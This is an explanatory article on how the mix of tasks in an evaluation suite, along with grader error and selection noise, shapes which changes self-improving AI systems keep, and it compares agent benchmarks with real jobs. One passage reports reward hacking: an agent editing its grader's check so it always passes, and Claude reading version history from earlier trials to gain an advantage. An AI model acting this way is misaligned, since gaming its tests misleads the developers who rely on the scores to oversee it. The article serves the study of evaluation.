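# How the Mix of Tasks in an Evaluation Suite Steers Self-Improving AI Systems

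## Evaluation suites and the systems that improve themselves against them

An evaluation suite is a collection of tests that developers run on an AI system to judge how good it is. A self-improving AI system also uses the suite to choose which changes to make to itself, by running the tests on each changed version and keeping the versions that score higher. The tests therefore affect what the system becomes. If most of them are about computer programming and none are about letter-writing, changes that help with programming will tend to survive, while a change that helps only with letter-writing will not raise the score. A suite's composition is the share of its score that comes from each type of task, or from each quality such as accuracy or politeness.

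### Items, graders and scores

The smallest unit of a suite is the test item, or task, which consists of an input and a rule for what counts as success. A task may be a school math question with a known answer, or a bug report from a real software project with the checks that a correct fix must pass. Many tasks now test agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps. An agent's harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together.

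The grader is whatever assigns the score. It can be code that compares the answer with a reference, another language model working from a written rubric, or a person. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the published test sets that developers use to compare models, and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a reference answer, 17.1% on a language model as judge and 13.0% on human ratings. Graders also make mistakes, sometimes large ones. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, in part because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

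To compare two versions of a system, developers usually boil all the results down to one number, the aggregate score. Most often this is the plain share of items passed. Say a suite has $N$ items, of which $n_t$ belong to type $t$, and the system passes a fraction $p_t$ of that type. Then the aggregate score is

$$S=\sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\,p_t .$$

Each task type carries a weight of $n_t/N$, its share of the items, whether or not anyone chose that weight. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support suite with refunds, cancellations and escalations. Suppose it holds 70 refund tickets, 20 cancellations and 10 escalations. Raising the pass rate on refunds by ten percentage points adds seven points to the overall score, while the same gain on escalations adds one. Refunds may count seven times as much as escalations only because refund tickets were the easiest to collect. Qualities that no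 grader checks, such as politeness, have a weight of zero.

Bean and colleagues describe the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. They found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they studied used only readily available datasets, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. They use the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show how convenience sampling can mislead. Contestants can't use calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score is a poor guide to how a model handles large numbers.

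Developers can average scores over all items, or average within each task type first and then across types. The second method would give refunds and escalations equal weight, which is not necessarily better. Where one item has several graders, developers can require a pass from all of them or set a threshold for a weighted sum. They must also decide how to count repeated attempts, because an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed at least once in three independent tries about 98% of the time, but in all three only about 42% of the time. Selecting for success on every try therefore favours reliable agents more than selecting for at least one success, which an agent can achieve if it can do the job only sometimes.

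### One turn of the loop

A self-improvement loop repeats a short cycle. Take the support agent again, with its suite of 100 tickets. The system first runs the current version of the agent on all 100, and it passes, say, 62. The system then reads the 38 failures and finds that in many of the refund tickets, the agent paid the customer before checking who the customer was. It proposes a fix, perhaps one more line in the prompt or a check in the code that blocks any payment before identification. It then runs the modified agent on the same 100 tickets, and this time the agent passes 67. Since 67 is higher than 62, the modified agent replaces the old one, and the next cycle starts from there. If the modified agent had passed only 60, the system would have discarded the change. The number of passes used to make this choice is called the development score.

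Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, write the cycle as

$$X^{(k+1)}=\mathcal{I}^{(k)}\bigl(X^{(k)};\Phi^{(k)}\bigr).$$

Here $X^{(k)}$ is what is being modified at version $k$, and $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback: test results, error messages, comments from people or judgements by another model. $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The evaluation suite enters through $\Phi$. In the support example, the improver uses the details of the failed tickets to propose changes, but only the total to accept or reject them.

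$X$ can stand for several different things. Prompts and tool descriptions are the easiest to change. A loop can also change the harness code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source. It can change the data or practice tasks on which a model trains, or the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. It can also change the improver itself, which is why $\mathcal{I}$ has a version number in the formula. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws the main distinction between changes to weights, which are slower to make but more stable and spread over many tasks, and changes to the harness, which are quick and easy to undo. A model that only corrects its own draft answer changes neither. Liu and colleagues count such a correction as persistent improvement only if it changes something reusable that also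 benefits the next task.

A self-improving system could, in principle, accept changes based on proof instead of test results. Ren and colleagues cite Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Such a machine would not need a sample of tasks to represent its purpose, but that purpose would have to be defined exactly. Today's systems usually accept a change because it did better on some tests, so changes are judged only on what those tests cover.

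In a strict loop, the AI system proposes changes and a fixed rule keeps or rejects them, with no person in between. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company adds that "we are not there yet". Most AI development happens in a looser development loop, in which people read the results and choose the changes, often with AI doing much of the work. For example, Anthropic's engineers first improved their coding agent, Claude Code, using feedback from colleagues and users. They later added tests, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering.

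It is not always obvious from the outside whether a fixed rule or a person chooses a system's next version. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, generated and modified its own problem-solving rules, but its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and weeded out unproductive rules by hand, according to Ren and colleagues. This matters for a suite's composition because a person, unlike a fixed rule, can notice that an agent has become rude even though no test covers rudeness, and can reject a change that raises the score. People who follow the score closely choose much as a fixed rule would, so evidence about how a suite steers a system can come both from coding agents that rewrite themselves and from chat models whose makers pick the next version.

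### Checking whether a gain carries over

A higher development score may partly reflect luck. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and the improver tries 20 changes that have no effect. Luck typically moves each score about five points either way, so the best of the 20 scores will be about 59 on average. An improver that keeps that change will record a gain of about nine points, though the agent's true pass rate is still 50%. Selection noise is the part of a gain that comes from picking the luckiest of many noisy results. Developers do not always check for noise. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

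The usual protection is to test on fresh items. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a test dataset as one that is separate from the training data. This separation is not quite enough in a self-improvement loop, because an improver can fit a system to a set of tasks without training on them, by keeping the changes that score well on those tasks. Held-out tasks must therefore be of the same kind as the development tasks but have played no part in choosing changes. For the support agent, another 100 tickets from the same queue would do, provided the improver had never used them to compare versions.

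Out-of-distribution tasks differ from the development tasks in kind or source. Tickets from another company would count, as would more distant tasks such as booking a journey or repairing a program. There is no agreed standard for how different the tasks must be, so it helps to check how its tasks differ in a given experiment. Transfer is improvement on any tasks that were not used to choose the changes.

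Held-out tasks help expose selection noise and changes that fit only particular items, but they are bad at revealing a wrong mix. If the fresh tickets come from the same queue, about 70 in every 100 will again be refunds, and an agent that has grown better at refunds and worse at escalations will look improved on them too. To detect the decline in escalations, evaluators have to look at each ticket type separately or bring in tasks from outside the queue.

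### The wrong mix and the dishonest pass

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law covers failures with different causes, two of which are easy to confuse.

A suite with the wrong mix of tasks can steer a self-improvement loop badly even when every item is sound and no pass comes from cheating. Anthropic warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization" and gives web search as an example. If developers test only whether an agent searches when it should, they may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. The Anthropic team working on search in the Claude chat product therefore wrote some questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and others that the model should answer from what it knows, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many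 rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

An agent that tampers with its grader passes without doing the task, for example by editing the check so that it always succeeds. Milder forms of cheating exploit something the developers left accessible. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials. The remedy is a sealed environment and a grader that the agent cannot reach. These measures would not help with the agent that searches too much, since it never cheated. A better mix of tasks would not stop an agent from editing its checks, either. Eriksson and colleagues likewise list the gaming of results separately from weak construct validity, which means that a test does not measure what its makers intend.

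A grading error is a different problem, but it can do similar harm in a loop. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that several of its tasks told agents to reach a stated score while the grader passed only those that exceeded it. Claude models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. METR was measuring finished models, so the error affected only their scores. A loop that selected on those tasks would presumably have favoured versions that disregard instructions.

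### Why this is a practical matter in late 2026

AI systems now do a large part of the work of building AI systems. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026), citing Anthropic's amended stock-market prospectus, reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. In the third quarter, the average daily volume of code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 figure. Volume of code is a crude measure of progress, and people still direct the models' development, but these figures show how much of the proposing and building has passed to the AI.

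Research is less automated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and did not run fully autonomously in any measured part of it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation, so the 26% is itself an aggregate score that depends on an AI's grading.

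Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its models may improve faster than it can properly measure them. Because data on the pace of progress arrive late, the company might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it has happened.

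## How the mix of tasks decides which changes survive

Suppose developers want a coding agent whose work will be 30% bug fixing, 30% test writing and 40% code review. Of the 100 tasks in their evaluation suite, 70 are bug fixes, 20 are test writing and 10 are code reviews, perhaps because a program can check bug fixes while reviews are hard to grade. The self-improvement loop tries a change that raises the agent's pass rate on bug fixes by five percentage points, lowers it on reviews by five points and leaves it unchanged on test writing.

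| Task type | Share of suite | Share of intended use | Change in pass rate | Effect on suite score | Effect on intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 70% | 30% | +5 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Test writing | 20% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code review | 10% | 40% | −5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | +3.0 | −0.5 |

The suite score rises by 3.0 points, so the loop keeps the change, although the agent is now half a point worse at the work its developers want it to do. The tasks and grades were all correct, and the agent did not cheat.

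In general, let $a_k$ be the share of the suite score that comes from task type $k$. Let $w_k$ be the share of that type in the intended use, meaning the mix of work that the developers want the system to do well, and let $\Delta p_k$ be the change in the pass rate. The loop keeps a change when $\sum_k a_k\,\Delta p_k>0$, but the developers benefit only when $\sum_k w_k\,\Delta p_k>0$. The difference between the two is

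$$\sum_k w_k\,\Delta p_k-\sum_k a_k\,\Delta p_k=\sum_k (w_k-a_k)\,\Delta p_k ,$$

which comes to −3.5 points in the example.

The range of harmful changes that get through is wide. For each point gained on bug fixes, the suite score still rises as long as reviews lose less than seven points, whereas the intended use can bear a loss of only three-quarters of a point. The loop also turns down changes that would help. One that adds five points on reviews and costs one point on bug fixes would improve the intended use by 1.7 points, but it lowers the suite score by 0.2. And the loop repeats. If the agent starts at 50% on everything and the loop keeps four changes like the one in the table, the suite score climbs to 62% while performance on the intended use slips to 48% and the pass rate on reviews falls to 30%. (Real changes would not add up so neatly.)

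Suite weights and use weights can differ even when no one has been careless. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives the example of a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. The choice of average can even determine whether a change counts as an improvement. Shortening the 2-metre spans to 1 metre lowers the engineer's average to 4.5 metres but raises the walker's to 7.2, because the long spans now take up eight-ninths of the bridge.

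### Proposals, acceptance and undetected losses

The mix affects which ideas the improver finds, before the loop accepts or rejects any change. If the coding agent passes half the tasks of each type, its 50 failures are 35 bug fixes, 10 test-writing tasks and 5 reviews. An improver that reads those failures for ideas will mostly find ideas about bug fixing.

This matters more if useful changes are specific, and some evidence suggests they are. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods for automatically rewriting an agent's harness, each on two starting harnesses and two benchmarks (banking and command-line programming), which produced 16 evolved agents. Wang and colleagues took 16 specific edits from eight of those agents, added each to the original harness, and compared the result with adding a generic reminder to check tools and verify results. Fifteen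 of the edits beat the reminder. The reminder itself changed the success rate by between −4.2 and +0.4 points. An improver is unlikely to write a specific fix for a problem it has not seen. In the method that Wang and colleagues later built, the model that diagnoses problems receives at most 30 records of the agent's runs. Thirty records drawn at random from the coding suite above would include about three reviews.

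Whether a new version is kept usually depends on its total score. The same method keeps a version if it passes more of the 19 or 20 validation tasks than the version it came from, with cost as a tie-breaker. A version that gains two tasks and loses one therefore counts as better, whichever task it lost.

Such trade-offs seem to be normal. Wang and colleagues ran each original and evolved agent eight times on every task. Each of the 16 evolved agents solved some tasks that its original had never solved, and failed every attempt at others that its original had solved at least once. One agent gained 13 of the 97 banking tasks and lost 10, while its average success rate on the 97 rose by 5.2 points. Some of those losses are probably bad luck, since an agent with a one-in-eight chance of solving a task will fail all eight attempts about a third of the time. But the traces of tasks with large shifts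 showed real differences in behaviour, such as agents stopping too early or giving a tool the wrong arguments. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit often affects more than the feedback covers, so it can help the tasks that supply the feedback and disrupt behaviour on others.

Could the developers catch the decline in reviews by looking at each task type separately? Probably not with ten reviews. If the true pass rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate, roughly the typical size of the error due to chance, is

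$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{10}}\approx 0.16,$$

or 16 percentage points, and the decline they are looking for is five points, half a task. Even the 16 is only a rough guide. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, argues against error bars based on the central limit theorem when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. Counting the outcomes exactly gives a similar picture, though: an agent with a true pass rate of 50% will pass three or fewer of the ten reviews, or seven or more, about one time in three. For a five-point drop to be twice the standard error of the difference between two versions, the suite would need about 800 reviews, assuming that the two sets of results are independent.

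### What economists found about partial measurement

The problem is older than AI. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, whose examples include universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) modeled the idea mathematically. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

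In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer cannot, and receives a fixed wage plus a commission $\alpha_1$ on the measured task. The best commission for the employer is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

In the numerator, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and $C_{12}$ describes how effort on one task affects the cost of effort on the other. (The denominator lowers the commission when the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.) If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, $C_{12}$ is positive, and the best commission falls as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable. If work on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative, and the employer should pay a larger commission than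 the measured task alone would justify.

In an extreme case, the best commission is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and they assume the job is worthless without the qualities the homeowner can't measure. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the builder's effort to it, so a fixed wage is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This assumes the builder will do some work without a bonus. A self-improvement loop has no real equivalent of the fixed wage, because without a score it has no basis for choosing changes. But the sign of $C_{12}$ does have an equivalent, which is whether getting better at one kind of task makes the system worse or better at another.

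In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI system that optimises an incomplete objective for a long time. People value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by reducing it slightly and spending the freed resources on an included attribute, so the optimisation would not have converged.

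Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and effect on the community's well-being. Suppose total value is the sum of these four amounts, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two can't fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality, none of the other two, and a total of about 14. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell traced the optimisation in their own version of the example, total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

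Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster. Their stronger theorem, that optimisation eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off, requires that an omitted attribute can fall very low and that pushing the world far in any direction leads somewhere impossible or undesirable. They also show that improving a partial objective can raise total value. This happens if the objective covers the attributes that currently yield the most value for the resources they use, the system wastes nothing, and the step is small enough. By the same reasoning, the first cycles of a loop with an incomplete suite may do good and later ones harm. In the opening example, politeness might fall to its minimum because it has no weight in the score, while code review probably would not because it has some.

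### The model of Wang and Huang

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted the multitask model to AI. Their main result rests on four assumptions: the work has at least two qualities, the evaluation covers fewer qualities than there are, the system responds to the evaluation, and its resources are limited. Quality $i$ is worth $w_i$ to the developers, and the evaluation pays a reward $r_i$ for it if it is among the measured ones. The system behaves as if it gave each quality an effective weight of

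$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the system's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by the developers' own aims. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation. For a loop that accepts changes on the score alone, $\lambda$ would presumably be close to 1, though the model that proposes the changes may follow some good practices regardless of the score.

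The system then divides a fixed budget of effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. By Proposition 1, no unmeasured quality gets more effort than it would under the division that is best for the developers. An unmeasured quality gets strictly less whenever both divisions give it some effort, and total value is lower. The proof uses the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true weight, which Wang and Huang call the distortion index $D_i=\tilde w_i/w_i$. This ratio is $1-\lambda$ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one, so effort shifts away from the unmeasured qualities when the budget is fixed.

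The proposition holds, but Corollary 1 does not. Parts (b) and (c) state that, with equal returns on every quality, a measured quality gets too much effort when $D_i$ is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. Suppose there are two qualities, each worth 1 to the developers, with returns equal to the square root of effort, an effort budget of 1 and $\lambda=0.5$. The evaluation measures only the first quality and gives a reward of 0.5 for it. The effective weights are then 0.75 and 0.5, so $D_1$ is 0.75, and the corollary implies that the first quality gets too little effort. But the system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights, so the first quality gets 0.69 and the second 0.31. The best division is half and half, so the first quality gets too much effort.

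To find the correct threshold, let $\mu^*$ be the budget multiplier for the system's own division of effort, meaning what one more unit of effort would add to the total that the system maximises. Let $\mu^{\text{best}}$ be the same thing for the developers' best division. At the two optima, $\tilde w_i\,g'(e_i^*)=\mu^*$ and $w_i\,g'(e_i^{\text{best}})=\mu^{\text{best}}$, where $g'$ is the marginal return on effort. Dividing one equation by the other, and using the fact that returns diminish, gives

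$$e_i^*>e_i^{\text{best}}\quad\text{exactly when}\quad D_i>\frac{\mu^*}{\mu^{\text{best}}}.$$

In the example the threshold is 0.451/0.707, or about 0.64, and 0.75 is above it. Only relative weights matter when the budget is fixed, so the only measured quality, here the first, always gets too much effort, however small its reward. A developer who used 1 as the cut-off could therefore raise the reward for a quality that already gets too much effort. The other half of the corollary can fail too. If three equally valuable qualities have rewards of 5, 2 and 0, with the same returns, budget and $\lambda$, the second has a $D$ of 1.5 but gets only about 20% of the effort instead of a third, because the first takes most of it.

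*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, replaces the index with a simpler measure based on coverage. It divides the coverage of a quality by that of the best-covered quality and subtracts the result from 1, so a quality with no tests gets a distortion of 1. If coverage means the number of items, code review in the opening example gets 0.86. This helps find gaps, but the formula leaves out what the developers want, so code review would get 0.86 whether it made up 40% of the intended use or 1%.

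Wang and Huang also argue that the gaps grow as agents get more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and each pair that interacts may add a quality worth testing, such as whether the agent passes the output of one tool correctly to the other. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers tends towards zero. But that share gives every quality equal weight, so a suite could cover a small share of the interactions and still cover most of those that users care about.

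### When the mix does little harm

If a change raises every pass rate by the same amount, the suite score and performance in the intended use improve equally, because both sets of weights add up to 100%. If a change makes no skill worse, it can't make performance in the intended use worse. The only harm a bad mix can do then is to make the loop miss improvements, for example by working on bug fixing and never on reviews.

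Transfer between skills also narrows the gap. Suppose each point gained on bug fixing brings $\tau$ points on test writing and on reviews. The suite then gains $0.7+0.3\tau$ points and the intended use gains $0.3+0.7\tau$. With no transfer, the intended use gains less than half as much as the suite. With $\tau=0.5$, it gains 0.65 points for every 0.85 the suite gains, and it declines only if $\tau$ is below about −0.43. Experiments would have to measure $\tau$, for example with models trained on mathematics and code. Wang and Huang accept that effort on measured qualities can improve related unmeasured ones. They add that the distortion weakens but remains as long as some unmeasured quality is imperfectly correlated with all the measured ones.

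The economic models may also exaggerate the trade-offs early in a system's development, because they assume that more effort on one task means less on another. If a coding agent's harness garbles file names, the agent will fail at all three jobs, and fixing the fault harms none of them. A self-improvement loop can probably find many such fixes early on, whatever the mix of tasks in its suite, and fewer later.

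### Composition error, selection noise and grader error

A score can also mislead a loop when its mix of tasks is perfect. Let $b_k$ be the undeserved credit that the grader gives on task type $k$, and $\varepsilon$ the part of the score that is luck. The gain that the loop records then exceeds the gain for the intended use by

$$\sum_k (a_k-w_k)\,\Delta p_k+\sum_k a_k\,\Delta b_k+\Delta\varepsilon .$$

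The first sum is composition error, and the second is grader error. The last term is selection noise when the loop picks the highest of many scores.

Noise alone can produce a convincing record of progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, analyse a loop in which no proposal has any effect. The loop scores the original system and then 99 useless proposals, and accepts each proposal that beats the current best. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, the $i$-th score sets a new record with probability $1/i$, so the expected number of accepted changes is

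$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\approx 4.2 .$$

If the errors are normally distributed, the recorded gain averages 2.51 standard deviations even though the true gain is zero. On a 100-task suite with a pass rate near 50%, that is a spurious gain of about 12.5 points. Chen and colleagues present this as a reference point, because in a real loop different versions tend to be lucky on the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept no changes.

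Something close to the null loop occurs in practice. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) followed eight runs of each of two methods that improve an agent's prompts or written skills, using Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. By the loops' own scores, the agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers ran every intermediate version eight times on the same tasks, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Some of the proposals were useful. In a separate pool of 100 candidate skills, the best one scored 57.5% on fresh tasks, against an average of 49.2%. But in a second pool, selection based on a single run picked the better of two candidates only 49.7% of the time. Acceptance rules such as REUSE aim to limit such errors. Of the 90 self-improvement studies that Chen and colleagues coded, 60% report a test on tasks not used for selection.

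Grader error tends to be larger and easier for a self-improvement loop to exploit, because one habit can earn undeserved credit on nearly every task. Zeng and colleagues examined 27 combinations of model and benchmark on which self-improvement methods had gained more than three points. For each combination, they added to the original agent only the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain. This recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The instruction typically adapted the agent to a grader that credited only one answer format, or to a version of the benchmark that differed from the official one. After the researchers repaired the evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

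Fresh tasks do not remove grader error if the same grader marks them. Chen and colleagues show that a final check overstates the true gain in proportion to how much of the first grader's bias it shares. For example, if the first grader is a model that has come to give the system six undeserved points for longer answers, and the final grader shares half of that bias, the final check will overstate the gain by three points.

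A larger suite reduces noise but does not correct composition error, and can make it worse. With 100 tasks, the harmful change from the opening example adds 3.0 points to the expected score, while the standard error of the difference between two versions is about seven points if their results are independent. The loop would keep the change about two times in three. With 10,000 tasks in the same proportions, it would keep the change almost every time. Where selection is as close to chance as Zeng and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench, the mix of tasks must act mainly through the changes that the improver proposes.

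## What agent benchmarks contain, compared with the work people do

Public agent benchmarks are lopsided in a similar way to the invented coding suite with 70 bug fixes in every 100 tasks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared the contents of 43 of these benchmarks with the jobs that Americans do. The team, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, chose benchmarks in which an agent acts step by step in an environment such as a web browser, and in which at least some tasks resemble paid work. Together they contain 72,342 tasks.

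### Matching test tasks to jobs

To describe human work, the researchers used O\*NET, a US government catalogue of the typical tasks and activities in 1,016 occupations. It groups the occupations into 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and lists 41 kinds of activity that cut across jobs, such as getting information or working with computers. The researchers call these activities skills. They used GPT-5 to match each benchmark task to every entry that applied in both lists. Employment and pay figures came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Nobody counts workers by activity, so for each skill the researchers weighted the number of people in each occupation by O\*NET's rating of the skill's importance to that occupation.

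GPT-5 read only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. Many benchmarks are repetitive, so the researchers drew tasks in batches of five and stopped once new batches added little to the range of jobs and skills. Most of the large benchmarks contributed 300 tasks each. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) hold 68% of all the tasks but supply 14% of the sample, so the percentages describe a typical benchmark better than they describe the whole pool. The researchers reshuffled the sampled tasks 500 times and found that the stopping point hardly depended on their order, but this check did not cover the about 62,000 tasks that GPT-5 never read.

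The main text says people checked the labels on 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on job families and 89.3% on skills. An appendix says three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. In either case, up to about one label in ten is in doubt. Many disagreements involved tasks like "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing.

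### Mostly computing

Computer and mathematical work accounts for 7.6% of US employment. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the study by the education company DeepLearning.AI, it accounts for 8,622 of the 19,179 examples that the researchers matched to job families, or about 45%. (There are more examples than sampled tasks, presumably because one task can count towards several families.)

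The project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, highlights that 92.4% of employment lies outside this field. That figure exaggerates the gap because it includes cooks and builders, whose work a software agent mostly can't do. Other desk work is a better comparison. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples, legal work 0.3%, and architecture and engineering 0.7%, although Wang and colleagues rate these fields as 88%, 70% and 71% digital. US employers pay managers about $1,326 billion a year and computer and mathematical staff about $564 billion, so per dollar of pay, the benchmarks contain roughly 75 times as many computing examples as management ones.

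Labelling errors could change the smallest of these numbers but not the pattern. The 0.3% for legal work represents about 58 examples. If 1% of the computing examples were really legal work, the legal share would more than double, but only to about 0.75%.

The digital percentages deserve more suspicion because the researchers got them by asking a language model to label each of an occupation's tasks as either digital or physical, with no third option. Some tasks fit neither label well, such as supervising legal assistants and presenting evidence in court, which are both on O\*NET's list of lawyers' tasks. Management's 88% therefore probably overstates how much of a manager's job an agent could do at a computer.

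Two of the 41 skills, getting information and working with computers, also dominate the tests, while interacting with other people hardly appears. The paper puts these two skills at less than 5% of employment, although its separate figures for them, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. An even split across 41 skills would give each about 2.4%, so working with computers has about an average share of employment and getting information has an above-average share. Their share of the testing, however, is unusually large. The scarcity of tests for dealing with people is a more serious gap, because nearly every job involves it.

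A benchmark can have many tasks and still cover few kinds of work. WebShop, a test of online shopping, has 12,251 tasks but touches only 8.7% of job families, while GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional deliverables, has 220 tasks and touches 47.8%, the joint highest figure in the study. All 43 benchmarks together touch 56.5% of job families and 85.4% of skills. A single example is enough to count, so a suite can touch a field and still give it almost no weight in the score.

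### A second map, from a company that sells tests

*A benchmark map of the US economy*, published by the company Mercor in October 2026, uses the same basic method to compare 29 benchmarks with 923 occupations and 18,797 occupational tasks. A task counts as covered if a language model has matched it to at least five benchmark items. By that standard, benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

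Mercor has a stake in this result. It sells training and evaluation data to AI laboratories, and in November its chief executive announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Reporting large gaps in benchmark coverage promotes that data, and Mercor says openly that it hopes to help fill them. It also calls the results provisional and points out that an incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look too low. The 90% figure, like the 92.4%, includes hours of physical work, and it relies on a language model's estimates of how long people spend on each task.

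The two maps can give very different impressions of the same field:

| Job family | Share of benchmark examples (Wang and colleagues) | Occupations with a covered task (Mercor) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | about 45% | 29 of 36 |
| Management | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |
| Legal | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |

Legal work is nearly absent on the first measure and well covered on the second. This is partly because Mercor's list includes different benchmarks, some of them its own, and partly because five items on one task are enough to count a whole occupation as covered, and there are only seven legal occupations. The first measure is more informative for a self-improvement loop because it shows roughly how much each field would count in the score.

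Mercor's map can't confirm the concentration in software, because Mercor limited the number of benchmarks per job family. It set the limit largely because of what it calls the "massive overrepresentation of software engineering and research tasks" in popular benchmarks. That choice is weak evidence for the pattern that Wang and colleagues measured.

Wang and colleagues conclude that testing follows economic value poorly. Mercor seems to disagree, since it finds that a task is more likely to be covered when its occupation has a larger total wage bill, and infers that the AI community is starting with the largest labour markets. Both could be right, because Wang and colleagues compare broad fields while Mercor compares single occupations. But Mercor selected its benchmarks partly for economic value, which may explain some of the correlation.

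Both maps also have the same gaps as O\*NET, so they can't show when a benchmark tests a task that O\*NET doesn't list. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 such tasks, as EconoTimes reported in *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026).

### The hidden mix in general benchmarks

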